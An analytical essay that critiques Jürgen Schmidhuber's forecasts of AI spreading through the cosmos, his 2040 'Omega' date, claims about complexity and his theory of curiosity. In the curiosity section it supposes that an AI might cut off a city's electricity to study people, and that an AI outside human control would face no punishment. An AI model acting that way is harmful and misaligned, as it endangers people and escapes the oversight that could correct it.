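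They consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the most vulnerable. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit with the force of a grenade. For the longest journeys, they estimate that about 31 probes must set out for one to arrive, and they allow 40. The number rises exponentially with the density of dust. With ten times as many dangerous grains, it would be 31 to the tenth power, or several hundred trillion probes for each of the most distant galaxies. Dust would damage slower probes much less, but they would reach fewer galaxies.

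| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Greatest distance, in billions of light-years | Bright galaxies within reach | Share of bright galaxies in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 0.07% |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 0.4% |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2.4% |

The percentages are small because space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. The philosopher Toby Ord explains the consequences in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). We can in principle observe regions that are now up to 46.4 billion light-years away. But a light signal that leaves Earth today will never reach anything that is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away, because the space ahead of it grows too fast. The volume within reach is therefore (16.5 / 46.4)³, or about 4.5 percent, of the observable volume. On average, about three more galaxies move out of reach each year.

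Schmidhuber's wording varies. In the Scientific American essay he writes of "the rest of the reachable universe", which is compatible with Ord's limit. In *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* he says that AIs will have plenty of time to colonise "the entire visible cosmos", and that intelligence will permeate it when the universe is about 55 billion years old. On the standard model of cosmology this is wrong, since more than 95 percent of the galaxies we can see are already out of reach. Intelligence could fill them only by arising there independently. He reasons that the universe will last many times its present age, which would be a good argument if the expansion of space were not accelerating. Ord notes that there is some evidence against the standard model, and that the limits may not hold if the acceleration does not continue.

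Even within the reachable part, AIs would eventually lose touch with each other. A probe travelling at nearly the speed of light could send a report back to Earth only from galaxies within about 8 billion light-years. In about 150 billion years, according to Ord, each group of galaxies will be cut off from all the others. In the Fridman interview, Schmidhuber imagines AIs in a universe a thousand times its present age, looking back and saying that the whole universe became intelligent almost immediately after the Big Bang. By then they probably couldn't detect any galaxy outside their own group or cluster, so they would know about the rest only from old records.

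### Why the sky looks empty

If expansion is so easy, other civilisations should have done it already. Arguments that expansion is likely therefore make it more puzzling that we see no sign of them. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues "Where are they?" in 1950, and the problem is now called the Fermi paradox. Armstrong and Sandberg make the problem harder by including other galaxies. They calculate that civilisations in 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. They also cite an estimate that three quarters of the stars in our galaxy that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun.

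Schmidhuber said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that as a boy he thought the huge voids between clusters of galaxies might be places where AIs were using the energy of all the stars. He dropped the idea when he learned that gravity explains the voids. Later he wondered whether dark matter, the invisible matter whose gravity holds galaxies together, might be AI civilisations that use their energy so efficiently that no light escapes. But our own galaxy also contains dark matter, and he could not explain why it still had visible stars. He now finds it plausible that "maybe we are the first", at least within the few hundred million light-years that we can reliably observe. He added that this would make humans much more important, because a nuclear war on Earth might affect the development of the whole universe. This is a larger role than he usually gives humans in his talks, though only as the species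 that starts the process.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) shows why being first need not be an extraordinary coincidence. People often multiply their best guesses for how common planets, life and intelligence are, and get a large number of civilisations. The result hides how uncertain the guesses are. Suppose our galaxy has 100 billion suitable planets, and the chance that a planet produces a civilisation is equally likely to be one in 100 million or one in 100 trillion. The first figure implies 1,000 civilisations and the second almost certainly none. The average is 500, yet there is still a 50 percent chance that the galaxy is empty. With realistic uncertainties, the paper finds that it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe. This is the best support for Schmidhuber's answer, because it lets him keep the claim that civilisations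 normally expand.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, a 2021 paper by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues, offers an explanation in which expansion is normal but we are not alone. It defines loud aliens as those that expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy. Hanson and his colleagues call them "grabby" in their simplest model. The paper starts from the observation that humanity seems to have appeared implausibly early in the history of the universe, unless intelligent life requires very few unlikely steps and habitable planets don't last long. Grabby civilisations would explain this. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise and see an empty sky, so any that does see one must have arisen early.

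Fast expansion also leaves little time for anyone to see it coming. If we ignore the expansion of space, a civilisation that sets out from a billion light-years away at 90 percent of the speed of light arrives after 1.11 billion years. Light from its departure arrives after one billion years, so observers here could see it only during the last 110 million years before it arrives. If this model is right, the expansion of Schmidhuber's AIs will end where they meet another expanding civilisation.

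AIs may also have expanded without our noticing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that industry run by AI in space might give off very weak signals, so an empty-looking sky would be little evidence of whether expansion is under way. The paper recommends searching for alien objects in the solar system, for instance in images of the Moon, and for galaxies whose starlight someone is harvesting. Armstrong and Sandberg similarly think that spreading secretly would be only slightly harder than spreading openly.

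This is difficult to reconcile with Schmidhuber's reason for expecting expansion, which is the energy and matter in space. If AIs left nearly all the stars undisturbed, they would leave most of that energy and matter unused. The same objection led him to drop the dark matter idea.

### Whether AIs would go

The futurist John Smart explains the silence with his transcension hypothesis, according to which advanced civilisations turn inward rather than seek to spread. In his view, they pack more and more computation and experience into smaller and denser spaces until they end up in something like a black hole, where he suggests they might be able to connect with all the other civilisations that have done the same. He compares this to the development of organisms, which differ individually but all pass through the same stages. In an essay for the website Centauri Dreams, he points to a historical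 tendency for the most complex networks to become more local and miniaturised, and he acknowledges that little science today can prove or disprove his broader beliefs about advanced intelligence.

Parts of a computer that are a metre apart can exchange a signal in a few billionths of a second, while parts on opposite sides of the galaxy need 100,000 years. An AI that cares about thinking fast would therefore gain nothing by spreading its computation across the galaxy. But it could stay compact and still send out machines to collect energy.

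The greater problem is that Smart's explanation works only if every civilisation makes the same choice. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* points out that even if 99 percent of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1 percent would be enough to raise Fermi's question. The same applies if 99 percent turn inward. Armstrong and Sandberg, who cite Smart's hypothesis as an example, add that the tendency would have to affect every group within each civilisation, whatever its values, which they think may be hard to believe. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* avoids part of this difficulty by suggesting that exponential growth may be unsustainable for intelligent civilisations, so some might want to expand but fail. That would explain why no civilisation keeps growing exponentially, but it is less clear why none expands slowly.

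Schmidhuber can use the same reasoning to argue for expansion, because his argument doesn't require most AIs to want it. In *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* he says that AIs that don't go where the resources are "won't have an impact". If even a few go, and their copies inherit the wish to go further, most of the AIs in the galaxy will eventually descend from them. Armstrong and Sandberg list several motives for expanding. Some groups might want to spread their values, others to escape a dominant power, and others to avoid losing everything in a single disaster. A civilisation with no interest in the galaxy might still occupy it to stop a rival from doing so.

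However, selection can work only if some AIs have goals that reward expansion, and many goals do not. The standard Gödel machine counts only the rewards it receives during its lifetime, so a machine that will run for 1,000 years gains nothing from a star it could reach in 10,000 years. An AI that values each year's reward 1 percent less than the last would value a reward 1,000 years away at about 0.004 percent of its full value. Expansion across the galaxy therefore requires AIs that care about the very distant future, or that copy themselves regardless of the reward.

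Expansion also requires that AIs be free to leave their solar system. If many AIs compete, as Schmidhuber expects, some would probably leave. A single dominant AI could prevent this, at least while all the others were still in one solar system. It might even send out probes to keep others from settling elsewhere. Armstrong and Sandberg describe such "police probes", which could wait unobtrusively around the stars they guard without using them for anything. AI would then have spread through the galaxy, as Schmidhuber predicts, but left most of it unchanged.

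## The claimed trend of the universe toward complexity

Schmidhuber explains the spread of AIs partly by competition, but he also presents it as the next stage of a process that began with the Big Bang. He claims that history is accelerating toward Omega, the convergence he expects around 2040, and that the universe moves toward higher complexity. Neither claim implies the other. If mass extinctions came faster and faster, history would accelerate while complexity declined. Complexity could also grow at a steady pace without converging on any date.

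### Two series that end in 2040

Omega began as an extrapolation from the history of computing. In *The New AI* (2003), Schmidhuber projected the "greatest moments" of that history into the future and called the result a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking". These moments were the first mechanical calculators from 1623, Charles Babbage's programmable computer of the 1830s, the beginnings of computer science and the first working computers between 1931 and 1941, and the World Wide Web in 1990. The gaps between them are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years. If the gaps keep halving, the remaining ones (25, 12.5 and so on) add up to 50 years, so the series ends in 2040.

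Three years later, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber extended the halving to more than 40,000 years of human history. He used an 80-year lifetime as his unit and allowed each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent".

| Lifetimes before Omega | Years before 2040 | Calendar date | Main events Schmidhuber assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 40,960 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans begin to spread from Africa |
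| 256 | 20,480 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 10,240 | 8200 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 5,120 | 3100 BC | Writing, first high civilisations |
| 32 | 2,560 | 520 BC | Greek science and democracy, major Asian religions |
| 16 | 1,280 | AD 760 | Book printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 640 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, European printing, voyages of exploration |
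| 4 | 320 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines |
| 2 | 160 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, germ theory |
| 1 | 80 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 40 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |
| 1/4 | 20 | 2020 | Still in the future when he wrote |

He updated the list in 2012 for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. He added the year 2030, when he expected there to be roughly as many humans as neurons in a brain's grey matter, and asked whether practical Gödel machines would then start a runaway evolution of "superminds".

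The later version, which he dates to 2014, starts from the Big Bang and divides by four instead of two. The table below compares the events he names in *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* with the dates scientists commonly give for them.

| Years before Omega | Event Schmidhuber assigns | Common scientific date |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8 billion | Big Bang | 13.8 billion years ago |
| 3.45 billion | Life on Earth | At least 3.5 billion |
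| 862 million | Animal-like life | About 575 million for the oldest clear fossils |
| 216 million | Mammals | About 225 million |
| 53.9 million | Primates | 55 million or more |
| 13.5 million | Hominids | 12 to 16 million, if the term covers all great apes |
| 3.37 million | Stone tools | 3.3 million |
| 842,000 | Control of fire | 800,000 to 1 million |

Eight more divisions give dates within the history of our own species, at about 211,000, 52,600, 13,200, 3,290, 822, 206, 51 and 13 years before Omega. The last falls in 2027. In his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), Schmidhuber rounds it to "more or less the year 2030" and says this is when many expect cheap AIs to have the power of a human brain.

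The fit is good except for the animals, but the two series follow different patterns. The halving series, if continued backward, has dates at 10.7 billion and 21.5 billion years ago and misses the Big Bang.

### How much the choice of events matters

An error of 10 percent sounds strict, but the dates in the halving series are close together. If we draw history on a scale that gives each halving the same length, the permitted windows around the dates cover this share of it:

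ln(1.1 / 0.9) / ln 2 ≈ 0.29

An event placed at random on that scale has a 29 percent chance of landing in a window. If a historian can choose among five important events for each milestone, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.71⁵, or about 82 percent. Dividing by four instead of two halves the share of history that the windows cover, so a good match is stronger evidence.

Some of Schmidhuber's events miss even these windows. Stone points from South Africa suggest that people used bows around 60,000 years ago, three times as long ago as his date for them. His milestone for 1400 includes both the Mongol Empire, which was at its largest around 1279, and the Reformation of 1517. Both are nearly 20 percent off.

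He has also changed the events while keeping the dates. In an anniversary essay titled *2006* (2007), the milestone for 2000 includes the dismantling of most of the deadliest weapons after the Cold War. The 2012 list replaces this with mobile phones. In 2006 he described the Mongol Empire as the largest and most dominant ever. By 2012 he had decided that only the Persian Empire had contained almost half of humankind, so he added it to the milestone for 520 BC and kept the Mongol Empire as the most dominant of the past 2,500 years.

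The longer series omits the formation of stars, the Milky Way and the Earth between the Big Bang and the first life. Between the first life and the first animals, it omits the oxygen that bacteria released into the air and the first cells with a nucleus. It includes mammals, primates and hominids because humans belong to all three groups. Every living species belongs to a nested set of groups like this, in which the smaller groups are younger. A similar series for house cats could list mammals at 225 million years ago, carnivores at around 50 million, the common ancestor of today's cats at 11 million, the small cats of the genus *Felis* at about 3 million and domestication at 10,000. The intervals between these dates also shrink toward the present, but few people would conclude from this that the history of cats is about to converge.

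Most of the events provide no evidence of when Omega will come. Moving it from 2040 to 2140 would change the date for mammals by less than a millionth. With a tolerance of 10 percent, only intervals shorter than 1,000 years can distinguish 2040 from 2140, so the case for 2040 depends on the last few milestones, which are also the hardest to judge because they are so recent.

The pattern cannot continue all the way to Omega. The twentieth division by four falls four and a half days before Omega, and the twenty-fifth about six minutes before it. Either the acceleration stops at some point, or events that happen several times an hour have to count as milestones.

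Schmidhuber wrote in *The New AI* that the upheaval of 2015, "if any", would involve universal learning algorithms and searches like the Gödel machine's. In 2006 he still expected the next radical change by 2015, and in 2012 he expected it before 2020. Neural networks did transform computing during those years, so he can reasonably claim to have been right about the date, but the methods he had named played little part.

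### Schmidhuber's doubts and other people's

Schmidhuber himself has made the best objection to Omega. After presenting the halving series, he discloses that he was born in 1963, would like to witness Omega and should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040, which may lead him to notice patterns that suit his wishes and miss others. He then imagines a historian in 1525 looking back on European printing (around 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps keep halving, they add up to 96 years from 1444, and history converges in 1540.

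He explains that such lists may reflect how people store the past. Suppose a society's history books give the same number of pages to the period from two to four lifetimes ago as to those from four to eight and from eight to sixteen. If each page has room for one important event, readers in any century will think events come twice as fast with every step toward the present, even if equally important things have always happened at the same rate.

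The historian of 1525 has a real counterpart in the American historian Henry Adams, who argued in 1909 that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. He gave the mechanical age 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, and the electrical age about 17. The next phase would last four years and bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical age had another hundred years to run, he wrote, the limit would come around 2025.

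The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who also predicts a singularity, has tried to avoid the problem of personal choice by combining lists of milestones from many sources. Schmidhuber replies that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporary and presumably share a bias. The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled one of the lists Kurzweil used, objects to the extrapolation because growth in nature usually follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential in its first half and then levels off. A record of acceleration is therefore consistent with either a coming slowdown or a coming singularity.

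In one of two responses printed directly after Schmidhuber's chapter in Eden and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses*, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello write that he has "tendentiously picked" advances that match the kind of AI he works on. Some of their evidence is now outdated. They considered IBM's question-answering system Watson the greatest AI achievement of the new millennium and doubted that neural networks had anything to do with language, a doubt that has since been proved wrong. But their complaint about selection does not depend on which kind of AI succeeds.

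In the other response, the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman leaves Omega aside and questions whether Schmidhuber's results bring machines any closer to the abilities of squirrels, nest-building birds or toddlers. Schmidhuber's theory describes an agent that receives a list of numbers at each time step and returns another list. Sloman cannot see how this relates to assembling a toy crane from a picture, where the structure keeps changing and each stage calls for different kinds of action. He would be "really impressed" by a robot that could do it. He also asks for mathematical and linguistic work at the level of outstanding school pupils, which language models have since produced. Assembling the crane requires the sort of manual skill that Schmidhuber agrees machines still lack, and that the factories in his forecast would need.

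### Complexity measured by description

The claim about complexity could be true even if Omega is an illusion. Others make similar claims. *Big History in its Cosmic Context* describes increasing "material-energetic complexity" as the usual foundation of Big History, the academic study of the past from the Big Bang to the present. In Deutsche Telekom's 2017 *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, Schmidhuber says that AI will take the universe to a higher level of complexity. He doesn't say how he would measure that level, and the several exact measures of complexity give different answers.

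The measure of complexity closest to Schmidhuber's own research is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of an object. A million zeros have a low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can print them. Random data therefore has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, and a gas whose molecules are scattered at random is more complex by this measure than an animal made of the same number of molecules. Schmidhuber therefore cannot mean a rise in Kolmogorov complexity when he says that the universe tends toward complexity.

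He also has a reason of his own to deny that it rises. In the *Annotated history* he lists a paper of 1997 on the simplest and fastest way to compute all possible universes. The method gives half of a computer's steps to the first program in a list of all programs, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, so every computable universe gets its turn. If ours is one of them and a short program computes it, then anyone who has that program can describe the state of the whole universe at any time t by adding the number t:

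complexity of the state at time t ≤ length of the program + about log₂ t

Let each step of the program last one Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the scale at which known physics stops working. The universe is then about 8 × 10⁶⁰ steps old, a number that takes 203 bits to write down. That is as much as 25 characters of ordinary text, and on this thesis it is roughly the most by which the Kolmogorov complexity of the universe can have grown since the Big Bang. By the time the universe is four times as old, when Schmidhuber expects intelligence to permeate it, two more bits will suffice. (This simplifies the physics, which has no single clock for the whole universe.)

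The conflict disappears if the claim is about parts of the universe. A short program can print every possible string of a million bits, even though almost every one has a complexity of about a million bits. In the same way, a simple universe can contain a complex Earth. But then the growth in complexity happens in particular regions, which need not be typical.

Mass production would add very little. A trillion identical factories take about 40 bits more to describe than one factory, apart from their positions.

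### Complexity measured by history and computing time

*Logical depth* fits Schmidhuber's claim better. The physicist Charles Bennett defined it as the time needed to produce an object from its shortest program, or from one nearly as short. A string of zeros is shallow because its program finishes quickly. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, because its program only has to copy out the list. A table of the best move in every chess endgame is deep, because a short program can generate it but takes a very long time to do so. Living things are plausibly deep, because their genes preserve the results of billions of years of trial and error. Bennett also showed that a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, so depth has to build up slowly, as complexity does in Schmidhuber's account.

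But depth can also build up where nothing interesting happens. Suppose a short program computes the exact positions of all the molecules in a sealed cup of coffee with milk, and there is no quicker way to find them. The program must run longer to reach later moments, so the exact state keeps getting deeper long after the milk and coffee have mixed.

Schmidhuber's own Speed Prior, an assumption about which universes are likely that he considers in *New Millennium AI*, also makes a very long future improbable. It assigns a combined probability of 1/n to all data that take more than about n steps to compute. If the number of steps needed to compute a universe grows in proportion to its age, a universe has about a one in four chance of reaching four times its present age (1/(4n) divided by 1/n). Its chance of becoming a thousand times as old, as in the scene he described to Lex Fridman, is about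 one in a thousand. He offers the Speed Prior as one possible assumption and could give it up, but it is hard to reconcile with a confident forecast for the next 40 billion years.

### Complexity measured by energy

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by *energy rate density*, the energy that flows through a system each second divided by its mass. It rises from about 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun to about 1.4 for a resting human, about 14 for a human brain and 350 for a processor that weighs two kilograms and draws 700 watts.

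Energy rate density, however, measures how intensely a system uses energy without accounting for what the system does with it. A kettle uses about 1,000 watts per kilogram, counting the water, which is far more than the brain uses. A chip that does the same calculations with half the power is better, yet it has half the energy rate density.

Chaisson's measure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If AIs turned half of Mercury's mass into solar collectors and caught all of the Sun's light, the collectors would handle about 2,300 watts per kilogram, far more than a brain. But the figure for the whole solar system would stay at 0.0002 watts per kilogram, because the Sun's output would not change. The measure therefore supports the claim that AI expansion continues the trend only if one excludes the Sun from the calculation.

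### Complexity measured by function

*Functional information*, which the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003 and developed in 2007 with the mineralogist Robert Hazen and others, starts from a task. If F is the fraction of all possible arrangements of a system's parts that perform the task at least as well as this one does, then:

functional information = −log₂ F

If one in 1,024 strands of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) can bind a certain molecule firmly enough, each of those strands has 10 bits of functional information. If only one in a million can, each has about 20 bits. In 2023 Hazen and a larger group proposed as a law of nature that a system's functional information increases when many different arrangements of the system undergo selection for some function.

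Of the four measures, this is the closest to Schmidhuber's reasoning, since he also expects selection to shape what survives. A working probe would score extremely high at reaching another star and building a copy of itself, because hardly any arrangement of 30 grams of matter can do both. But the score depends on the task, and the same probe would score close to zero at composing music or understanding physics.

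Selection for fast copying can even make things simpler. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman put the RNA of a virus into a test tube with what it needed to multiply, and repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube before the copying finished. Short strands copy faster, so they became the most common. After 74 transfers the RNA had lost more than 80 percent of its length, including the parts it needed to infect a cell. Probes racing each other across the galaxy would undergo similar selection, since light and simple machines take less energy to launch and less time to build. If most AIs in the galaxy descend from the fastest copiers, they may be less complex than those that stayed at home.

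### How complexity can rise and then fall

One well-established trend in physics is that entropy, a measure of disorder, almost never decreases in a closed system. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the physicist Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette examined how complexity changes as entropy increases, using a simulated cup of coffee that they called the coffee automaton.

The cup is a square grid, with cream particles in the top half and coffee particles in the bottom half. At each step the simulation picks two neighbouring particles of different kinds at random and swaps them. To estimate entropy, the researchers compressed the grid with an ordinary file-compression program and measured the size of the resulting file. To estimate complexity, they blurred the grid by averaging over small squares, then compressed the blurred picture. The blurring removes random detail but keeps any larger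 patterns.

At the start both files are small, because white above black takes few words to describe. As the liquids mix, the entropy rises and eventually levels off. The complexity also rises at first, while tendrils of cream reach into the coffee, but falls again as the blurred picture becomes an even brown. A system can thus grow more complex for a long time without tending toward a complex final state.

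Large-scale complexity never became significant when the particles moved independently of each other. The researchers also had to adjust their method of blurring, because rounding the averages could create false patterns. In larger cups, peak complexity grew roughly with the grid's width, not its area, which suggests that the complexity was mostly at the border between the two liquids.

The universe began in a smooth, simple state, and on the standard picture it will end in another, with the stars burnt out and matter thinly spread. We live in between, and complexity may still be rising. The simulation does not show when the universe's complexity will peak. Some stars will shine for trillions of years, so Schmidhuber's AIs could have far more time ahead of them than has passed so far. But the growth so far would look the same whether the peak was close or very distant.

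The record would also look much the same if growth in complexity were rare. Only complex beings can study the past, and all of them will find that it led from simple matter to themselves, however unusual that was. Schmidhuber partly accepts this. In the *Annotated history* he writes that the Sun will make the Earth too hot for life as we know it in a few hundred million years, and that humans were perhaps "incredibly lucky" to evolve in time. If the Earth is also the first planet in our part of the universe to produce expanding AI, as he thinks possible, the trend toward complexity has not produced such AI anywhere else we can see, and it nearly failed to do so here. That makes it hard to treat the trend as a general law that will spread AI across the galaxy. His case for expansion has to rest on what AIs could do and on which of them would leave the most copies.

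### What a universe could want

In the keynote that TelecomTV reported in 2017, Schmidhuber said that the universe "wants to make its next step towards high complexity". In the Deutsche Telekom interview he said that by building AI "we are giving a helping hand to the entire universe", and gave this as part of the reason he isn't worried. People can only help something that has an aim, so his reassurance depends partly on the universe having one. Whether such an aim would oblige humans to approve is a separate question.

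We normally say that a creature wants something if it tries another way to get it when one is blocked. A thirsty dog walks round a fence to get to water. Nothing like this happens in the history of the universe. If an asteroid had sterilised the Earth two billion years ago, no known process would have made up for the loss by speeding up evolution on another planet.

We could instead give the universe a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever happens and 0 to everything else. The universe would then always get what it wanted, but the same would be true of a stone rolling down a hill, and the function wouldn't help anyone predict anything. Humans are part of the universe, so in a loose sense the universe wants AI because some people do, but in the same sense it also wants to stop AI because other people do.

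Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit priest and paleontologist from whom Schmidhuber borrowed the word Omega, could have meant the sentence literally, since he believed that God was drawing evolution toward a final point. Schmidhuber's nearest equivalent to God would be whoever runs the program that computes the universe. But the program in his 1997 paper computes every possible universe, including those where nothing ever becomes intelligent, so whoever ran it would not be favoring ours.

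## Why AIs would lose interest in humans

If the universe has no aim for AIs to carry out, their interests will depend on their own motives. Schmidhuber gives two reasons to expect that most of them will take little interest in humans in the long run. The first comes from his theory of curiosity, in which an agent studies something until it has learned what it can and then moves on. The second is that agents are most interested in their own kind, as politicians are in other politicians and frogs in other frogs. He often gives both reasons in the same answer, but they predict different things. A curious AI would be fascinated by humans at first, whereas an AI that cared only about its own kind would ignore them once other AIs existed.

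### How artificial curiosity works

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it has seen and done. One part of it, the compressor, tries to describe this history in as few bits as possible. (A predictor does much the same job, since an agent that can predict an event doesn't have to store it.) A learning algorithm keeps looking for shorter descriptions, and a controller chooses what the agent does next. Whenever the learning algorithm finds a shorter description, the controller receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

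curiosity reward = length of old description − length of new description

Both descriptions must cover the same data, because the history keeps growing. If the agent compared yesterday's description with today's description of a longer history, the new one could be longer even though the agent had learned something important. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, also counts the length of the predictor and of the corrections to its errors. Otherwise, a predictor could get a perfect score by memorising the whole history.

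Suppose an agent can watch three screens, each showing 1,000 binary digits. The first shows the results of coin tosses. The second shows only zeros, a pattern the agent learned long ago. The third shows a random-looking block of 100 digits ten times in a row, a repetition the agent hasn't noticed yet. For simplicity, assume that an instruction such as "print this ten times" takes 20 bits.

| What the agent studies | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
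|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Zeros | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Repeating block, first look | 1,000 | 520 | 480 |
| Repeating block, second look | 520 | 120 | 400 |
| Repeating block, third look | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The agent can't shorten its description of the coin tosses or the zeros any further by studying them, so only the repeating block brings any reward. It first notices that the second half of the digits copies the first half, so it stores 500 digits and an instruction to print them twice. Then it finds the 100-digit block, and after that the screen is as boring as the zeros.

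The rewards from the repeating block add up to 880 bits, the difference in length between the first description and the last. Rewards from any fixed set of data add up the same way, so their total can never exceed the length of the first description.

The controller is meant to learn where progress is likely. In an example from the 2010 paper, red boxes each contain a new pattern that is easy to learn, while blue boxes contain noise. The agent soon learns to open the next red box, even though it has never seen what is inside. Schmidhuber thinks people work the same way. When he was learning to juggle three balls, he could keep them up for one second, then two, then four, and he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he made progress.

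Some small-scale evidence supports the theory. Experiments in Schmidhuber's laboratory showed that curiosity rewards can help an agent collect other rewards faster, and in 2005 a related measure of surprise explained some patterns of human visual attention better than earlier approaches had. However, these results concern simple artificial worlds and eye movements, while Schmidhuber uses the theory to forecast what superintelligences will find interesting.

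### When people would stop being interesting

In the Scientific American essay, the AIs that remain fascinated with life do so "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". The formula doesn't reward an agent simply for observing new behaviour, so the fact that people never do quite the same thing twice is not enough to hold an AI's attention forever.

An AI that records everything that happens in a town might need a billion bits for the raw record of a day, which its model of human life cuts to ten million. The remaining bits mostly record chance details, such as who happened to meet whom and which words they used. If the AI can't improve its model any further, it gets no reward from the ten million bits each new day adds, even though they are as unpredictable to it as coin tosses.

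But people also invent new patterns, and the AI does get a reward for learning these. If someone makes up a card game, the AI might need 1,000 bits to record each round until it works out the rules, and only 400 afterwards. New languages, kinds of music and branches of mathematics would give it more to learn. A sufficiently intelligent AI might eventually learn how people invent such things, so that it learned less from each new game or language than from the last. Schmidhuber seems to assume this would happen. It's plausible, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

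The AI also couldn't be sure that it had finished learning about humans. No general method can find the shortest description of a given set of data, so an AI that had found nothing new in humans for a century couldn't rule out that it had missed something. The digits of pi, for example, look random to any purely statistical learner, yet a very short program computes all of them.

A curious AI would probably lose interest in people long before it fully understood them. Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, writes that babies and scientists lose interest in things they expect to remain unpredictable despite some effort. An AI could therefore give up on humans because they were too hard to understand. It could also turn to something easier to learn about. According to the 2008 paper, an agent will get bored with data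 when other data would take less effort to compress. If an hour spent on humans saved 1,000 bits and an hour on other AIs saved 5,000, the agent would study the AIs, however much it still had to learn about humans.

Schmidhuber's best argument rests on this comparison rather than on the condition he usually states. AIs that think much faster than people would produce new patterns at a much higher rate. AIs would then find each other more interesting than humans, even if humans never ran out of things to teach them.

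An AI that already understood people could still gain a little reward by finding faster ways to compute what it knew about them. In one of Schmidhuber's measures, halving the running time counts the same as saving one bit. If the AI found a program that reproduced all of human history a thousand times faster, it would gain about ten bits, which is less than the agent gained from a glance at the repeating block.

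The forecast also depends on which version of curiosity engineers build. Schmidhuber's first curious agent, in 1990, was rewarded for its prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that it would learn from them. He changed this in 1991 because such an agent can get stuck watching noise. An AI of the 1990 type would stay interested in humans as long as they remained partly unpredictable. According to the 2008 paper, other researchers have since used prediction errors as rewards, so curious AIs may not all follow the later design.

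### Watching and experimenting

In Schmidhuber's theory, a "fascinated" AI is closer to a laboratory scientist than to a naturalist who only watches. An agent can have fun, as he puts it, by finding better descriptions of the data it already has or by acting to produce new data and learning from that. An AI could do the first with human archives without disturbing anyone. But the controller exists to choose actions, and the main advantage Schmidhuber claims over ordinary learning programs is that his agents run their own experiments.

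Suppose an AI could save 1,000 bits by watching a city for a year, or 5,000 bits by cutting off the city's electricity and seeing how people responded. An AI motivated only by saving bits would cut off the electricity. The formula scores experiments only by the bits they save, so it doesn't distinguish harmless experiments from cruel ones.

Curiosity gives the AI a reason not to destroy what it is studying, because it aims to maximise total reward over its whole life and dead subjects produce no new data. But this protects humans as a group more than any particular human, since an AI with ten thousand cities to study would lose little by ruining one of them.

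In Schmidhuber's framework, the agent's total reward combines the curiosity reward with an external one, for instance by adding them. A penalty of more than 4,000 for cutting off the electricity would make watching the better choice. He describes the same arrangement in children. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he says that we let children explore the world but punish them when they burn ants with a lens. The child is very interested in the ants, but the punishment is what protects them, and an AI that had outgrown human control would have nobody to punish it.

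### Attention to one's own kind

*Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview by the consulting firm BCG, contains the fullest version of his other reason. Schmidhuber argues that people are mostly interested in other people because they share goals, and so can cooperate or compete. He says politicians, reporters and frogs are also mostly interested in their own kind. Superintelligent AIs, he says, will likewise be mostly interested in other superintelligent AIs, "and not so much in frogs and humans and ants".

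In The Hindu, Schmidhuber takes the idea further, saying that a man's worst enemy is another man, and that his best friend is also another man, or a woman. He describes love as the extreme case of shared goals leading to collaboration, and war as the opposite extreme.

His examples fit the conclusion only if we ignore most of what these agents do. Frogs watch for flies and herons as well as for other frogs. Politicians study voters, and reporters spend much of their time on politicians. Farmers take a close interest in locusts, which are very unlike them, because both want the same crop. In each case the agent is interested in whatever can help or hinder it, and similarity is only a rough guide to what that is.

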